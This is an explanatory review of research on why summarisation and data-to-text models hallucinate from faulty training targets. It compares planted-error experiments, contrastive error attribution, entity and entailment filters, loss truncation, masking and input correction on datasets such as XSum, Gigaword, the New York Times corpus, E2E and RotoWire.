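To test the search on errors whose origin they knew, Ladhak and colleagues planted some in XSum. In training examples with "England" in both the article and the target, they changed it to "China" in the target with a probability of one half. In one altered target, a goal by Lucy Bronze takes China into the World Cup quarter-finals, though the article describes England's match against Norway. The other swaps were Wales to Scotland, Australia to France and London to Belfast. Each swap altered between 722 and 2,383 targets, or 0.35% to 1.2% of XSum's training data. After training on this data, BART made all four substitutions in its own summaries.

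Most earlier evidence that models learn hallucinations from their targets was correlational. Maynez and colleagues found similar rates of added content in targets and outputs, but an article that leaves a lot out might lead both a journalist and a model to add things. The planted-error experiment changed randomly chosen targets and kept the articles the same, so the changed targets are the only evident reason BART wrote "China" in a summary about England.

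Ladhak and colleagues state that a model trained on the original XSum would not make these errors, but they give no error rates for either model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, measured both rates in a similar experiment with large language models. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 question-and-answer examples. In 100 of these, they changed Canada to Korea or, in a separate run, Ag (the symbol for silver) to Na (sodium). These models repeated the error on 78% to 87% of 150 new questions, while models trained on clean data never made it.

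Both experiments show that errors in about 1% or 10% of a dataset can be enough to cause hallucination, but the errors were more common than that in the contexts where they occurred. About half of the targets that should have said "England" said "China". As with the burglary reports that sometimes name a town, the model with the lowest loss would therefore give "China" a probability of about one half. If only one in a hundred such targets had been wrong, beam search would probably have kept writing "England". Errors that are rare in the whole dataset can still cause hallucination when they make up a large share of one type of example, as they did in the New York Times reviews.

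### Critics whose names the article leaves out

The Linguistic Data Consortium's *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* (2008) contains over 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, with more than 650,000 summaries written by library scientists. These summaries often begin with the name of the article's writer, as in "Joanne Starkey reviews Villa Doria restaurant". The library scientists could presumably see the byline, but the model's input does not include it. A model can therefore learn from such pairs to start the summary of a review with a critic's name that is not in the input. When Ladhak and colleagues trained BART on the corpus, it attributed a review of the play *Snakebit* to Ben Brantley, while the human-written summary names Peter Marks.

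Ladhak and colleagues' name filter uses spaCy and the same any-word rule as Nan and colleagues, but it checks only people and discards the whole example if one of them has no match. It removed about 23,000 examples. After retraining, the share of summaries with an invented person fell by 60%, from 18.05% to 7.14%. They also used this rule to count errors in the outputs, so the result has the same bias as Nan and colleagues' results. For this reason, they call the filter an "oracle" and use it as a benchmark for their own method.

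After filtering, ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 44.54 to 44.94, whereas filtering XSum usually lowered ROUGE scores. A wrong critic's name doesn't match the reference, so leaving it out does little to lower the score. The rise may also be due to chance, since the study doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

### From an error back to its source

Ladhak and colleagues' own method, contrastive error attribution, needs no tagger to judge the training data. For the New York Times, it had five steps:

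1. They collected 20 of BART's summaries that contained an invented person.
2. They corrected each one by hand with as few changes as possible. For example, BART had attributed a travel article on Naples to Michael Mewshaw, so they deleted the name and began the summary with "Travel article on Naples".
3. They took a version of BART saved early in training and made two copies. They trained one copy on the corrected summaries and the other on the faulty ones, for five gradient steps each. A gradient step is a small adjustment of the model's parameters that lowers its loss on the given texts.
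4. They calculated the loss of every training example under both copies and subtracted one from the other.
5. They trained a classifier to distinguish the 500 examples with the highest scores from the 500 with the lowest. The classifier then ranked the whole training set, and they removed the examples at the top.

If $x'$ is the input of a training example and $y'$ its target, the score in step 4 is

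$$S(x', y') = \ell(x', y'; \theta_{\text{corrected}}) - \ell(x', y'; \theta_{\text{faulty}})$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and each $\theta$ stands for the parameters of one copy. A high score means that the example became harder to predict as the model learned the corrections, which suggests that it teaches the error.

An example with invented numbers shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose the target about Joanne Starkey has a loss of 21 under the corrected copy and 18 under the faulty one, which has been trained more on opening with a critic's name. The target's score is then 3. A news summary about Naples might have losses of 15.1 and 15.0, a score of only 0.1, because both copies have been trained to write about Naples. A method that looked only for examples similar to the faulty summary could easily pick the Naples news summary, since most words in the faulty summary are correct.

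Tests with planted errors confirm that this comparison is essential. Ladhak and colleagues used five faulty summaries for each swap and tested how well several methods ranked the altered targets. BM25, a standard search engine formula, ranks training examples by the words they share with the error. TracIn estimates an example's influence by comparing the gradients that the example and the error produce during training. The table shows each method's area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. A method scores 100 if it ranks every altered target above every unaltered one, and a random ranking scores roughly the percentage of altered targets in the data.

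| Swap | Targets altered | Random | BM25 | TracIn | Contrastive error attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England to China | 2,383 | 1.2 | 31.7 | 5.7 | 94.1 |
| Wales to Scotland | 1,881 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 90.3 |
| Australia to France | 722 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 91.7 |
| London to Belfast | 1,234 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 96.4 |

On the London swap, the score fell from 96.4 to 86.5 when Ladhak and colleagues removed the classifier, and to 17.7 when they also removed the comparison with corrected summaries. Adding the comparison and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2.1 to 86.8. Correcting more summaries helped only a little. On the Wales swap, the score without the classifier rose from 69 with five corrections to 72 with ten, then levelled off.

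### Removing 20,000 or 50,000 examples

Real errors were harder to trace. The next table compares the methods on the New York Times data. It adds BARTScore as a baseline, which compares the model's internal representations of texts. For each method, Ladhak and colleagues retrained BART on the examples left after filtering.

| Method | Examples removed | Summaries with an invented person | ROUGE-L |
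|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| Name filter | 23,000 | 7.14% | 44.94 |
| BM25 | 20,000 | 16.04% | 44.22 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.81% | 43.67 |
| BARTScore | 20,000 | 15.00% | 44.28 |
| BARTScore | 50,000 | 14.27% | 43.11 |
| TracIn | 20,000 | 17.16% | 43.16 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86% | 41.16 |
| Contrastive error attribution | 20,000 | 11.90% | 43.82 |
| Contrastive error attribution | 50,000 | 5.24% | 42.51 |

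When each method removed about the same number of training examples, the hallucination rate was 7.14% with the name filter and 11.90% with contrastive error attribution. Contrastive error attribution overtook the filter only after removing more than twice as many examples. The filter could not remove that many, because its rule rejects only 23,000. Ladhak and colleagues did not try applying the filter first and then using contrastive error attribution to choose further examples to remove.

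A random ranking of the New York Times training examples scored 17.75, so about 18% of the targets must fail the name rule. The unfiltered model therefore invented people almost exactly as often as its targets named people missing from the articles. If 23,000 examples are about 18% of the training set, the full set had roughly 130,000, and removing 50,000 discarded more than a third of them.

TracIn's ranking was barely better than random, at 21.0, and removing its top 50,000 examples left the rate of invented people almost unchanged. Having less data therefore can't explain much of the improvement in the New York Times case, although a smaller training set alone did improve faithfulness in Aharoni and colleagues' study.

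It also doesn't fully explain the two-point loss in ROUGE-L, since removing 50,000 examples with BM25 lowered the score by only 0.9 points. Some of the loss probably comes from correct guesses that the model no longer makes. For a column about the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr., both the original model and the one trained on name-filtered data correctly named the columnist, George Vecsey. After filtering with contrastive error attribution, the summary began "Article discusses" and left Vecsey out. A model has a fair chance of guessing who writes a regular column, and a reader may want to know.

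Contrastive error attribution also ranked highly some faulty target summaries that the filter had missed. SpaCy did not recognise Joanne Starkey or the music critic Jon Pareles as people, so the filter kept summaries that credited reviews to them. On the full training set, the method scored 44.7 when measured against spaCy's labels, but some of its apparent mistakes were errors in those labels. Ladhak and colleagues give examples of such cases but no count, so it is unclear how much these cases contributed to the final result.

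Other researchers would find it hard to settle this by repeating the experiment, because the corpus's provider had withdrawn it from the Linguistic Data Consortium's catalogue by February 2024.

### Why 7% remained after filtering

BART still named critics after training on the filtered data. For *Snakebit*, it replaced Ben Brantley with Stephen Holden, another incorrect name. One likely reason is that the targets spaCy misread still trained the model to start a review's summary with a name. Another is the tolerant matching rule. The *Snakebit* article mentions a character called Michael, so the filter would have accepted a target that credited the review to any critic with that first name.

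The rate was lower after 50,000 removals, at 5.24%, which suggests that some of the remaining errors came from targets the filter had kept. But the larger removal may also have left fewer reviews of any kind in the training set, giving the model fewer chances to learn how their summaries usually begin.

Other errors may not come from faulty targets. Kalai and colleagues' result implies that some would remain even with perfect data, and Ladhak and colleagues accept that their method may not help when a model has learned a misleading pattern. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studied such patterns by linking certain family names to personal attributes in artificial training data. Models then made consistent errors about people with those names, even after fine-tuning that taught the models to decline questions. If most theatre reviews in a newspaper have the same author, a model can learn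 to name that person from targets that are all correct, so deleting false targets would not remove the association.

### Tracing errors in large language models

The source of a large language model's error may lie in trillions of words of pretraining text, and searching that text for matching passages takes much less computation than estimating influence. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a response from OLMo, a model with public training data, and 4.6 trillion tokens of text in about 4.5 seconds. They warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output.

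Only some hallucinations have matches in the training data. *HALoGEN* reports that, in one case, up to 72% of the non-existent software packages a model recommended appeared in pretraining data. But when models described meetings that never took place between historical figures, the two names rarely occurred together in the training data.

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, looked for associations between words instead of whole statements. They searched each prompt for the few words that still triggered the same hallucination when the rest of the prompt changed. For OLMo, they counted how often training documents that contained the trigger also contained the hallucinated words. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. In one example, adding that a singer never watched *The Lion King* made OLMo more likely to name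 Elton John, who wrote songs for the film. The correlation fits the idea that models learn such errors from their data, but only changing the data and retraining could confirm it.

Recent experiments with planted errors support Ladhak and colleagues' decision to compare faulty and corrected outputs. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some with wrong answers, and tried to find the wrong examples with four tracing methods. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.64 to 0.94 when they measured each example's effect on the answer or on the answer's lead over the strongest alternative, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured its effect on the accompanying explanation. An invented name is likewise a few words in a mostly correct summary, and comparing the summary with a corrected version isolates those words.

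Deleting the right examples may not help, even once they are found. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing small, influential subsets of training data reliably reduced unwanted behaviour in language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) deleted influential examples to change how often four models declined unanswerable questions, but the effects were weak and inconsistent. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had a much stronger and more lasting effect. They deleted only 2.5% of the data, whereas Ladhak and colleagues removed at least 15%.

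Rewriting would suit the New York Times summaries well, although Luo and colleagues did not test it on invented names. Changing "Joanne Starkey reviews Villa Doria restaurant" to "Review of Villa Doria restaurant" would keep the example and show the model what to write when the article doesn't name the critic. Ladhak and colleagues made the same kind of correction by hand in 20 of BART's outputs, but used the corrected versions only to decide which training examples to delete.

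## Headlines filtered by entailment or by training loss

An entity filter misses a false headline if every name in it also occurs in the text. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020) used a broader test, removing any headline that a classifier judged not to follow from the text. Kang and Hashimoto used no outside check and skipped the headlines on which their model had the highest training loss. Masking keeps every example but doesn't train the model on the unsupported words.

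### Headlines written for a longer text

In the usual version of Gigaword, the input is only the first sentence of an article, about 31 words out of an average of 478. The journalist wrote the headline for the whole article, so it can contain details missing from the input. The Japanese News Corpus, with 1.8 million headlines, has a similar problem because it includes only the first three sentences of each article. Matsumaru and colleagues trained their models on it and tested them on JAMUL, a set of 1,524 Japanese articles with their headlines.

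Three people judged 1,000 pairs from Gigaword and 1,000 from JAMUL. By majority vote, 70.3% of the Gigaword headlines followed from the first sentence, close to Kang and Hashimoto's 65%. In JAMUL, 61.4% followed from the first three sentences. When the judges saw the full articles, the figures rose to 92.8% for Gigaword and 94.2% for JAMUL.

Giving the model the whole article would therefore have fixed about three quarters of the unsupported headlines in Gigaword and 85% of those in JAMUL, without deleting any examples. Matsumaru and colleagues decided against it because longer inputs take more computation to train on and might lead to worse headlines, and because the Japanese training data lacked the full text. Current models can easily read a 500-word article, so anyone who has the full text should probably try using it before filtering.

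### An entailment filter for headlines

For English, Matsumaru and colleagues started with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to recognise entailment. They trained it further on 761 of their labelled pairs, and it classified 91.7% of another 179 correctly. Filtering with this model kept 2.7 million of Gigaword's 3.8 million training pairs, or 71%, almost exactly the share that people had judged to be entailed. If the model's errors were evenly split between supported and unsupported headlines, about 6% of the remaining headlines would still be unsupported, down from 30%.

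The Japanese classifier was weaker. No large Japanese entailment dataset existed, so crowd workers labelled 12,000 pairs, with five workers per pair. Matsumaru and colleagues used only the 6,711 pairs on which at least four workers agreed, and even on these clearer cases the classifier was only 83.9% accurate. It kept 49% of the training pairs. If 61.4% of the training headlines were supported, as in JAMUL, it must have discarded at least a fifth of the supported ones.

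To make up for the lost data, they used self-training. A model wrote new headlines for the texts whose original headlines had failed the test, and they added these pairs to the training set. The table compares the results on unfiltered test data. All figures except the number of pairs and ROUGE-1 are percentages.

| Test data | Training data | Pairs | ROUGE-1 | Headline words found in input | Judged entailed by classifier | Judged truthful by a person |
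|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | Full | 3.8m | 35.80 | 75.4 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| Gigaword | Filtered | 2.7m | 35.24 | 77.6 | 91.5 | – |
| Gigaword | Filtered, with self-training | 3.8m | 35.85 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 85.3 |
| JAMUL | Full | 1.7m | 48.08 | 89.1 | 90.3 | 89.9 |
| JAMUL | Filtered | 0.8m | 46.08 | 90.1 | 95.7 | – |
| JAMUL | Filtered, with self-training | 1.7m | 45.62 | 90.7 | 96.3 | 92.7 |

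On Gigaword, self-training recovered the small loss in ROUGE and made the headlines more faithful. In effect, it rewrote the bad targets instead of deleting them. On JAMUL, ROUGE-1 fell by two points after filtering and by another half point after self-training. Matsumaru and colleagues suggest that filtering may have left too little data for self-training to work, or that the new headlines differed too much in style from the journalists' own.

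The classifier that chose the training data also scored the outputs, so the human ratings are stronger evidence. One person rated 109 headlines per model for each dataset. The number of truthful headlines rose from 84 to 93 on Gigaword and from 98 to 101 on JAMUL. If the two Gigaword sets were independent samples, a gap of nine or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The rater didn't assess the models trained on filtered data without self-training, so the ratings can't show how much each step contributed.

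One improved headline is about militants who killed five men in a village. The article's first sentence gives no location. The model trained on the full data placed the killings in Kashmir, whereas the journalist's headline placed them in southern Egypt. After filtering and self-training, the model named no place. An entity filter might have achieved the same. It would have had less effect on another headline, about rising Tokyo stocks, which added that the dollar was lower against the yen. That is often true when Tokyo stocks rise, but the text doesn't mention it.

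Entailment filters can also leave very little data in smaller languages. In Aharoni and colleagues' study of 45 languages, the classifier accepted an average of 41% of the training summaries, from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese. In Scottish Gaelic, 557 of 1,313 examples remained. Some of the rejected summaries may have been good, because the classifier had no training on entailment in most of these languages. Aharoni and colleagues also tried keeping every example and adding a marker to each input to show whether its summary had passed. At test time, they always used the marker for a supported summary. This loses no data, but the model still trains on the bad summaries and depends on the classifier's labels to separate them from the good ones.

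### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, needs no tagger or classifier. It relies on the idea that a model has more trouble predicting a fact that isn't in its input. In their 300 hand-checked Gigaword headlines, the average loss was 34.3 for those that needed new facts and 20.5 for the rest. Of the headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% needed new facts. The method has three steps:

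1. Train on all the data in the ordinary way. Early losses are a poor guide to which targets are bad, and even a bad headline can teach the model to write fluently. On Gigaword, this stage took half of the 200,000 training steps.
2. Find the cutoff that separates the share $c$ of examples with the highest losses from the others, using the last 10,000 examples. Update it regularly.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of every example above the cutoff to zero, so that it no longer changes the model.

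They justify this with a bound on the total variation distance, $TV$, between the model's text and human text. This distance is 0 if no classifier could tell the two apart and 1 if a perfect classifier always could. They prove that

$$TV^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}K + 2c + c^2$$

where $K$ is the amount by which the model's loss on the remaining examples exceeds the lowest possible loss. Without truncation, a single target to which the model gives zero probability makes $K$ infinite, and the bound is useless. If truncation removes the worst 10% and the model fits the rest perfectly, the distance is at most $\sqrt{0.21}$, or 0.46.

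However, the bound is informative only when $c$ is below about 0.41, since the distance cannot exceed 1. Kang and Hashimoto used $c = 0.6$ on Gigaword. Taken literally, this also means they skipped 60% of the headlines, though they had found fault with only 35%. Even if they skipped every bad headline, 38% of the good ones were skipped too.

To generate reliable headlines, Kang and Hashimoto sampled many from a model trained with loss truncation and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Crowd workers then rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. These headlines averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the journalists' headlines, many of which contain facts missing from the input. But Kang and Hashimoto didn't apply the same selection to the ordinary model's headlines, so it is unclear how much of the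 gain came from loss truncation.

### Do bad targets have a high loss?

Flores and Cohan tested this assumption on XSum, CNN/DailyMail, Cochrane, ASSET (simplified sentences) and MedEasi (simplified medical text). They counted a target as bad if it had an unsupported entity, and entities included dates, numbers and some medical conditions. They measured the losses of a BART model before and after fine-tuning it on each dataset.

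Good and bad targets had about the same average loss before fine-tuning. The table shows the averages after fine-tuning. The last two columns compare entity words within the same bad targets.

| Dataset | Bad targets | Good targets | Unsupported entity words | Supported entity words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 0.651 | 0.437 | 1.592 | 0.331 |
| MedEasi | 0.080 | 0.032 | 2.070 | 0.443 |
| ASSET | 0.055 | 0.034 | 3.392 | 0.300 |
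| CNN/DailyMail | 0.134 | 0.112 | 1.842 | 1.447 |
| XSum | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.946 | 1.354 |

Bad targets had a higher loss than good ones in every dataset, and all five differences were statistically significant. But the losses overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate good and bad targets cleanly. The gap was much wider for entity words, except in XSum. Most words in a target are not entities, so the non-entity words largely determine its total loss and hide the difference.

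In XSum, unsupported entity words had a lower loss than supported ones. This is likely because Flores and Cohan started from a version of BART that had already been fine-tuned on XSum, including these targets. Once a model has learned to predict an unsupported name, its loss on that name is low.

Flores and Cohan then based the cutoff on entity words alone. Their score for a target is

$$\text{score} = -\sum_{t \in E} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

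where $E$ is the set of positions occupied by entities. If the score is above the cutoff, training skips the whole example. Since this is a sum, a target with many supported entities can score higher than one with a single invented name, and a target without entities always stays. The method may therefore favour targets that name very little.

The next table gives the percentage of outputs with an unsupported entity. The last two columns are for their two entity filters.

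| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by entity words | Sentences deleted | Examples discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

No method was best on every dataset. Using entity words helped most on Cochrane, but ROUGE-L there fell from 44.7 to 21.8, so the model probably left out a lot of supported content too. On CNN/DailyMail, deleting sentences halved the hallucination rate, while discarding examples barely changed it. This is hard to explain, because both filters remove every unsupported entity they find.

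Each figure comes from a single training run. On XSum, the two filters produced almost identical training sets, of 110,754 and 110,745 examples, yet the results differed by 0.7 points, which gives some idea of how much results vary by chance. The choice of model can matter more than the choice of method. With loss truncation on CNN/DailyMail, Google's Flan-T5 produced unsupported entities in 25.7% of its outputs, and BART did in 58.8%.

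### Skipping single words

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, applied loss truncation to individual tokens. They had found that BART learns to copy from the article early in fine-tuning and learns XSum's unsupported details later. So they trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, then ignored the half of the tokens with the highest losses for another 5,000. This reduced automatically measured factual errors on XSum without increasing copying, and ROUGE scores stayed similar. Skipping whole summaries instead of individual tokens didn't help.

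They suggest that averaging the loss hides the errors, since perhaps three or four words in a 20-word summary are wrong. If 16 words have a loss of 1 and four invented words have a loss of 4, the average is 1.6. A fully supported summary with slightly unusual wording could easily have the same average.

One of their examples is a target about the rugby player Jack Lam, where the source article gives only his surname. After the first 5,000 steps, training ignored "Jack" and "until 2018", neither of which the article supports. It also ignored the first part of "flanker" but kept the ending "er", which is easy to predict once the model has seen "flank".

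Cao and colleagues object that ignoring a bad word doesn't teach the model what to write instead. From this target, the model learns to write "Lam" after "Jack", but never learns to write it straight after "flanker", so it may continue to invent first names.

Cao and colleagues found only a small benefit when they tested Goyal and colleagues' trained model. Compared with ordinary BART, the share of summaries that passed DAE rose from 34.6% to 36.6%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 42.2 and the share of entities judged false rose slightly, from 17.2% to 17.8%. When they trained a version that ignored 70% of tokens, 41.7% of summaries passed DAE, but ROUGE-1 dropped to 35.5.

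### Masking unsupported words

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, also leave individual words out of the loss, but they use DAE to choose them. The loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_t M_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $M_t$ is 0 for a word that DAE judges unsupported and 1 for any other. The word stays in the target, so the model still sees it when predicting the words that follow.

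DAE, which Goyal and Durrett introduced in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), checks each grammatical link in a summary separately. If the article mentions seven games and an arrest, DAE can accept the link between "seven" and "games" but reject one that makes the games the thing arrested. For masking, a word counts as unsupported if any of its links fails. Goyal and Durrett trained DAE on 2,000 summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. It found 84% of such words in other summaries, but 38% of the words it flagged were actually supported. They chose this version of DAE by its performance on the same test data, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy a little.

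The experiment compared masking with ordinary training and loss truncation, using 50,000 XSum examples for each method. All three models started from a BART model already fine-tuned on XSum.

| Training | Words judged unsupported | Summaries with an error | Human factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1 |
| Masking | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5 |

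The first two measures favour masking because they also come from DAE. The human score doesn't depend on DAE. Seven people judged each of 50 summaries per model, and the score is the percentage of judgements that were "factual". Its nine-point gain suggests that masking works even with an imperfect detector, though 50 articles is a small sample.

### More faithful, or just more copying?

A model can become more faithful simply by copying more of its input. To test for this, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, divided Gigaword into four groups by the share of each headline's words that occur in the input, and trained a separate BART model on each group. These models show how faithful BART becomes through copying alone. Three people judged headlines for 200 articles.

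| Model | Headline words copied from input | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Masking with DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| BART trained on the third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| BART trained on the group with most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Both methods improved faithfulness but also increased copying. A straight line between the last two models predicts faithfulness of about 87.8% at loss truncation's level of copying and 87.5% at masking's, and neither method exceeded these values. On WikiHow, a dataset of instructions, masking did better than copying alone would predict, but loss truncation again did not.

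The entailment filter may also have worked partly by making the model copy more. On Gigaword, filtering and self-training raised the share of headline words found in the input from 75% to 80%, and Matsumaru and colleagues did not compare the result with a model that copied as much. More copying may be acceptable in headlines if it reduces errors, but it is a bigger drawback when readers need a summary that condenses or explains a difficult text.

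### Which errors each test can catch

Entailment covers the widest range of errors. One Gigaword text reports that a British promoter signed three world title contenders, and its headline is "Three foreign boxers join British stable". The judges rejected the headline, apparently because the text doesn't indicate that the boxers are foreign. An entity filter would probably accept it, since both "three" and "British" occur in the text. The judges accepted "70,000 employees" for a text with "69,700 local people to work", although a strict number check would reject it.

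Models' summaries often contain errors that involve only supported names. When Goyal and Durrett checked 100 BART summaries from XSum by hand, 40% of the errors misstated information in the article rather than adding to it. In principle, an entailment classifier can detect these errors, such as a false relation between two people named in the article.

However, an entailment classifier normally classifies the headline as a whole, so it doesn't identify the words to cut. An entity check does, and a person can quickly verify its result. Good classifiers also need suitable labelled data. Goyal and Durrett found that models trained on artificial errors, such as swapped names, did little better than guessing on real XSum summaries, with accuracies of 51% to 54%. Training DAE on human labels raised its accuracy to 79%, but their best model trained on such labels reached only 56% on CNN/DailyMail.

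Loss needs no labels, so it is attractive for languages and subjects without good taggers or classifiers. But it can't separate an unsupported target from one that is merely difficult. Cao and colleagues give the example of a summary that requires arithmetic on figures in the article. Such a summary may be correct and still have a high loss. A falsehood can also have a low loss if it is common. If 90% of burglary reports named a town that the input lacks, and half of those towns were Leeds, a well-trained model would give Leeds a probability of 0.45. Its loss would be only 0.8, so loss truncation would probably keep the examples that teach the model to write "Leeds".

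## Descriptions of tables, where every value can be checked

In data-to-text generation, the input is a set of fields and values instead of an article. A program might turn a restaurant's details into a short recommendation, or a basketball game's statistics into a match report. If a table gives Dwight Howard 26 points, a program can check a sentence about his points by looking up the value, whereas an entailment classifier can only estimate whether a headline follows from a text. Developers can also edit the table to fit the target, which would be impractical with a news article.

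### Correcting the input to match the text

The E2E dataset contains 42,061 training descriptions of restaurants. Each input lists up to eight attributes, such as the price range and area, and crowd workers wrote about eight descriptions per input. The workers often omitted, changed or added information. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) gives the example of Cotto, a riverside coffee shop with prices below £20. One worker said it was in the city centre and didn't mention the price.

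They measure such faults with the slot error rate, where a slot is an attribute of the input:

$$\text{slot error rate} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{missing} + \text{wrong}}{\text{slots in the input}}$$

Cotto's input has seven slots. The description omits one and gets another wrong, so its error rate is 2/7, or 29%. The average for the training data was 17.7%.

Dušek and colleagues wrote regular expressions that recognise each attribute in a description, then changed the input to match it. For Cotto, they changed the area to "city centre" and deleted the price, which kept the example in the training data. The model only has to learn to express what is in the input, so Cotto's real location doesn't matter.

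A manual check of 200 examples showed that the rules had made mistakes in 39. One description gave "a price range of £20". The rules failed to recognise the price and deleted it from the input, so the target contained an unsupported number. Still, the slot error rate after correction was only 4.2%. The training set shrank by 20%, but only because examples whose inputs also occurred in the test set were removed.

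The table gives slot error rates in percent on the original test set, averaged over five training runs. TGen is a neural generator that writes several candidates and picks the one that seems to match the input best.

| System | Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen | Original | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 4.27 |
| TGen | Only added facts corrected | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.00 | 3.09 |
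| TGen | Only missing facts corrected | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| TGen | Fully corrected | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| TGen, first candidate only | Original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
| TGen, first candidate only | Fully corrected | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

Correcting the training inputs cut TGen's errors by 97%, but very few of those errors were hallucinations. Most were omissions, which an entity filter doesn't detect. Correcting only the added facts is closest to what such a filter would do, and it removed just over a quarter of the errors. Dušek and colleagues suggest that correcting missing facts also helped by making the inputs more varied. Full correction raised the number of distinct training inputs from 4,862 to 8,362.

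Clean data did not help every system this much. SC-LSTM, an older generator that handled E2E poorly, went from 31.5% to 29.4%.

### Removing the same examples

Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART on E2E after deleting every example that the same rules would have corrected. They also tried contrastive error attribution, their method for tracing a model's errors to training examples, with only five hand-corrected descriptions as a guide. The next table includes BLEU, which, like ROUGE, measures overlap with the references.

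| Examples removed | Slot error rate | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08% | 53.42 | 33.81 |
| All those the rules flag | 1.43% | 54.44 | 35.42 |
| Chosen by TracIn | 5.08% | 54.10 | 34.90 |
| Chosen by contrastive error attribution | 2.76% | 54.19 | 35.19 |

All three methods removed the same number of examples. A random ranking scored 50.5 at finding the examples that the rules flagged, so they must have flagged about half of the training data. That is more than the 40% that E2E's creators found faulty by hand, and some of the flagged examples were probably fine.

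Removing half of the training data did no visible harm, and ROUGE and BLEU rose. About 20,000 descriptions may be enough, since each expresses at most eight attributes. The smaller training set can't explain much of the improvement, because removing the same number of examples with TracIn left the error rate at 5.08%.

The same rules selected the data and scored the outputs, but this is less of a problem here than in the news experiments because Dušek and colleagues checked the rules against 400 of TGen's outputs and found only two mistakes.

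Neither study compared correction with removal on the same model. If the rules already exist, correcting the inputs is probably better, since it keeps all the data and adds variety. Error attribution is more useful when there are no rules yet, because writing them takes work. Dušek and colleagues had to study hundreds of examples closely to write theirs.

### Checking basketball reports against the box score

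RotoWire pairs the statistics of about 4,900 professional basketball games with journalists' reports, which average 337 words. The input, called a box score, contains several hundred records. Each record has an entity, a type and a value, such as Dwight Howard, points and 26.

In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2020) found that about 40% of the reports' content has no match in these records. In 30 reports, 44% of the unsupported statements were about history, such as winning streaks and career highs, and 21% were about the teams' schedules. The rest described moments during the game, combined several players' statistics, or gave a judgement, for instance that one player had carried the team. Models learn to write unsupported statements too. In one generated sentence, the Houston Rockets won "on the road", although the table lists them as the home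 team.

Wang removed unsupported sentences in five steps:

1. Convert number words to figures and give each player and team a single name.
2. Work out whom each sentence is about. A pronoun refers to the player or team that the report mentioned last.
3. Use the wording to find the type of each number, and compare the number with that record. "Channing Frye furnished 12 points" needs a record of 12 points for Frye.
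4. Keep a run of sentences about the same player or team if at least one number in it matches. Delete the others.
5. Discard any report with fewer than five matching records.

Wang estimates that 98% of the matches are correct and that the rules find 95% of all true matches. The fourth step is more lenient because it keeps an unsupported sentence if an adjacent sentence contains a correct number.

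Wang also added newer games, which brought the total to 7,500. Trimming shortened the average report in this larger collection from 334 words to 206.

### Numbers that are not in the table

Some numbers in the reports are correct but don't appear in the table, because the journalist calculated them. Wang did the most regular kinds of these calculations and added the results to the table. The new fields include a team's total shots, the points scored by its starters and its substitutes, its points over several quarters, and the gap between the teams in each quarter or half. This raised the share of numbers in the reports that match a value in the table only from 72% to 74%.

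Wang's rules remove other calculated numbers, such as the combined score of two star players, because adding the totals for every possible combination would make the table much longer. If each team has 12 players, there are 132 pairs of teammates for every statistic.

Statements about earlier games are harder still. Thomson, Zhao and Sripada (2020), in *Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality*, quote a report that Al Horford had at least 20 points and 10 rebounds in three of his last five games. They considered it impractical to list every such combination in advance and doubted that models of the time could learn the arithmetic. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but they would still need the statistics from the earlier games.

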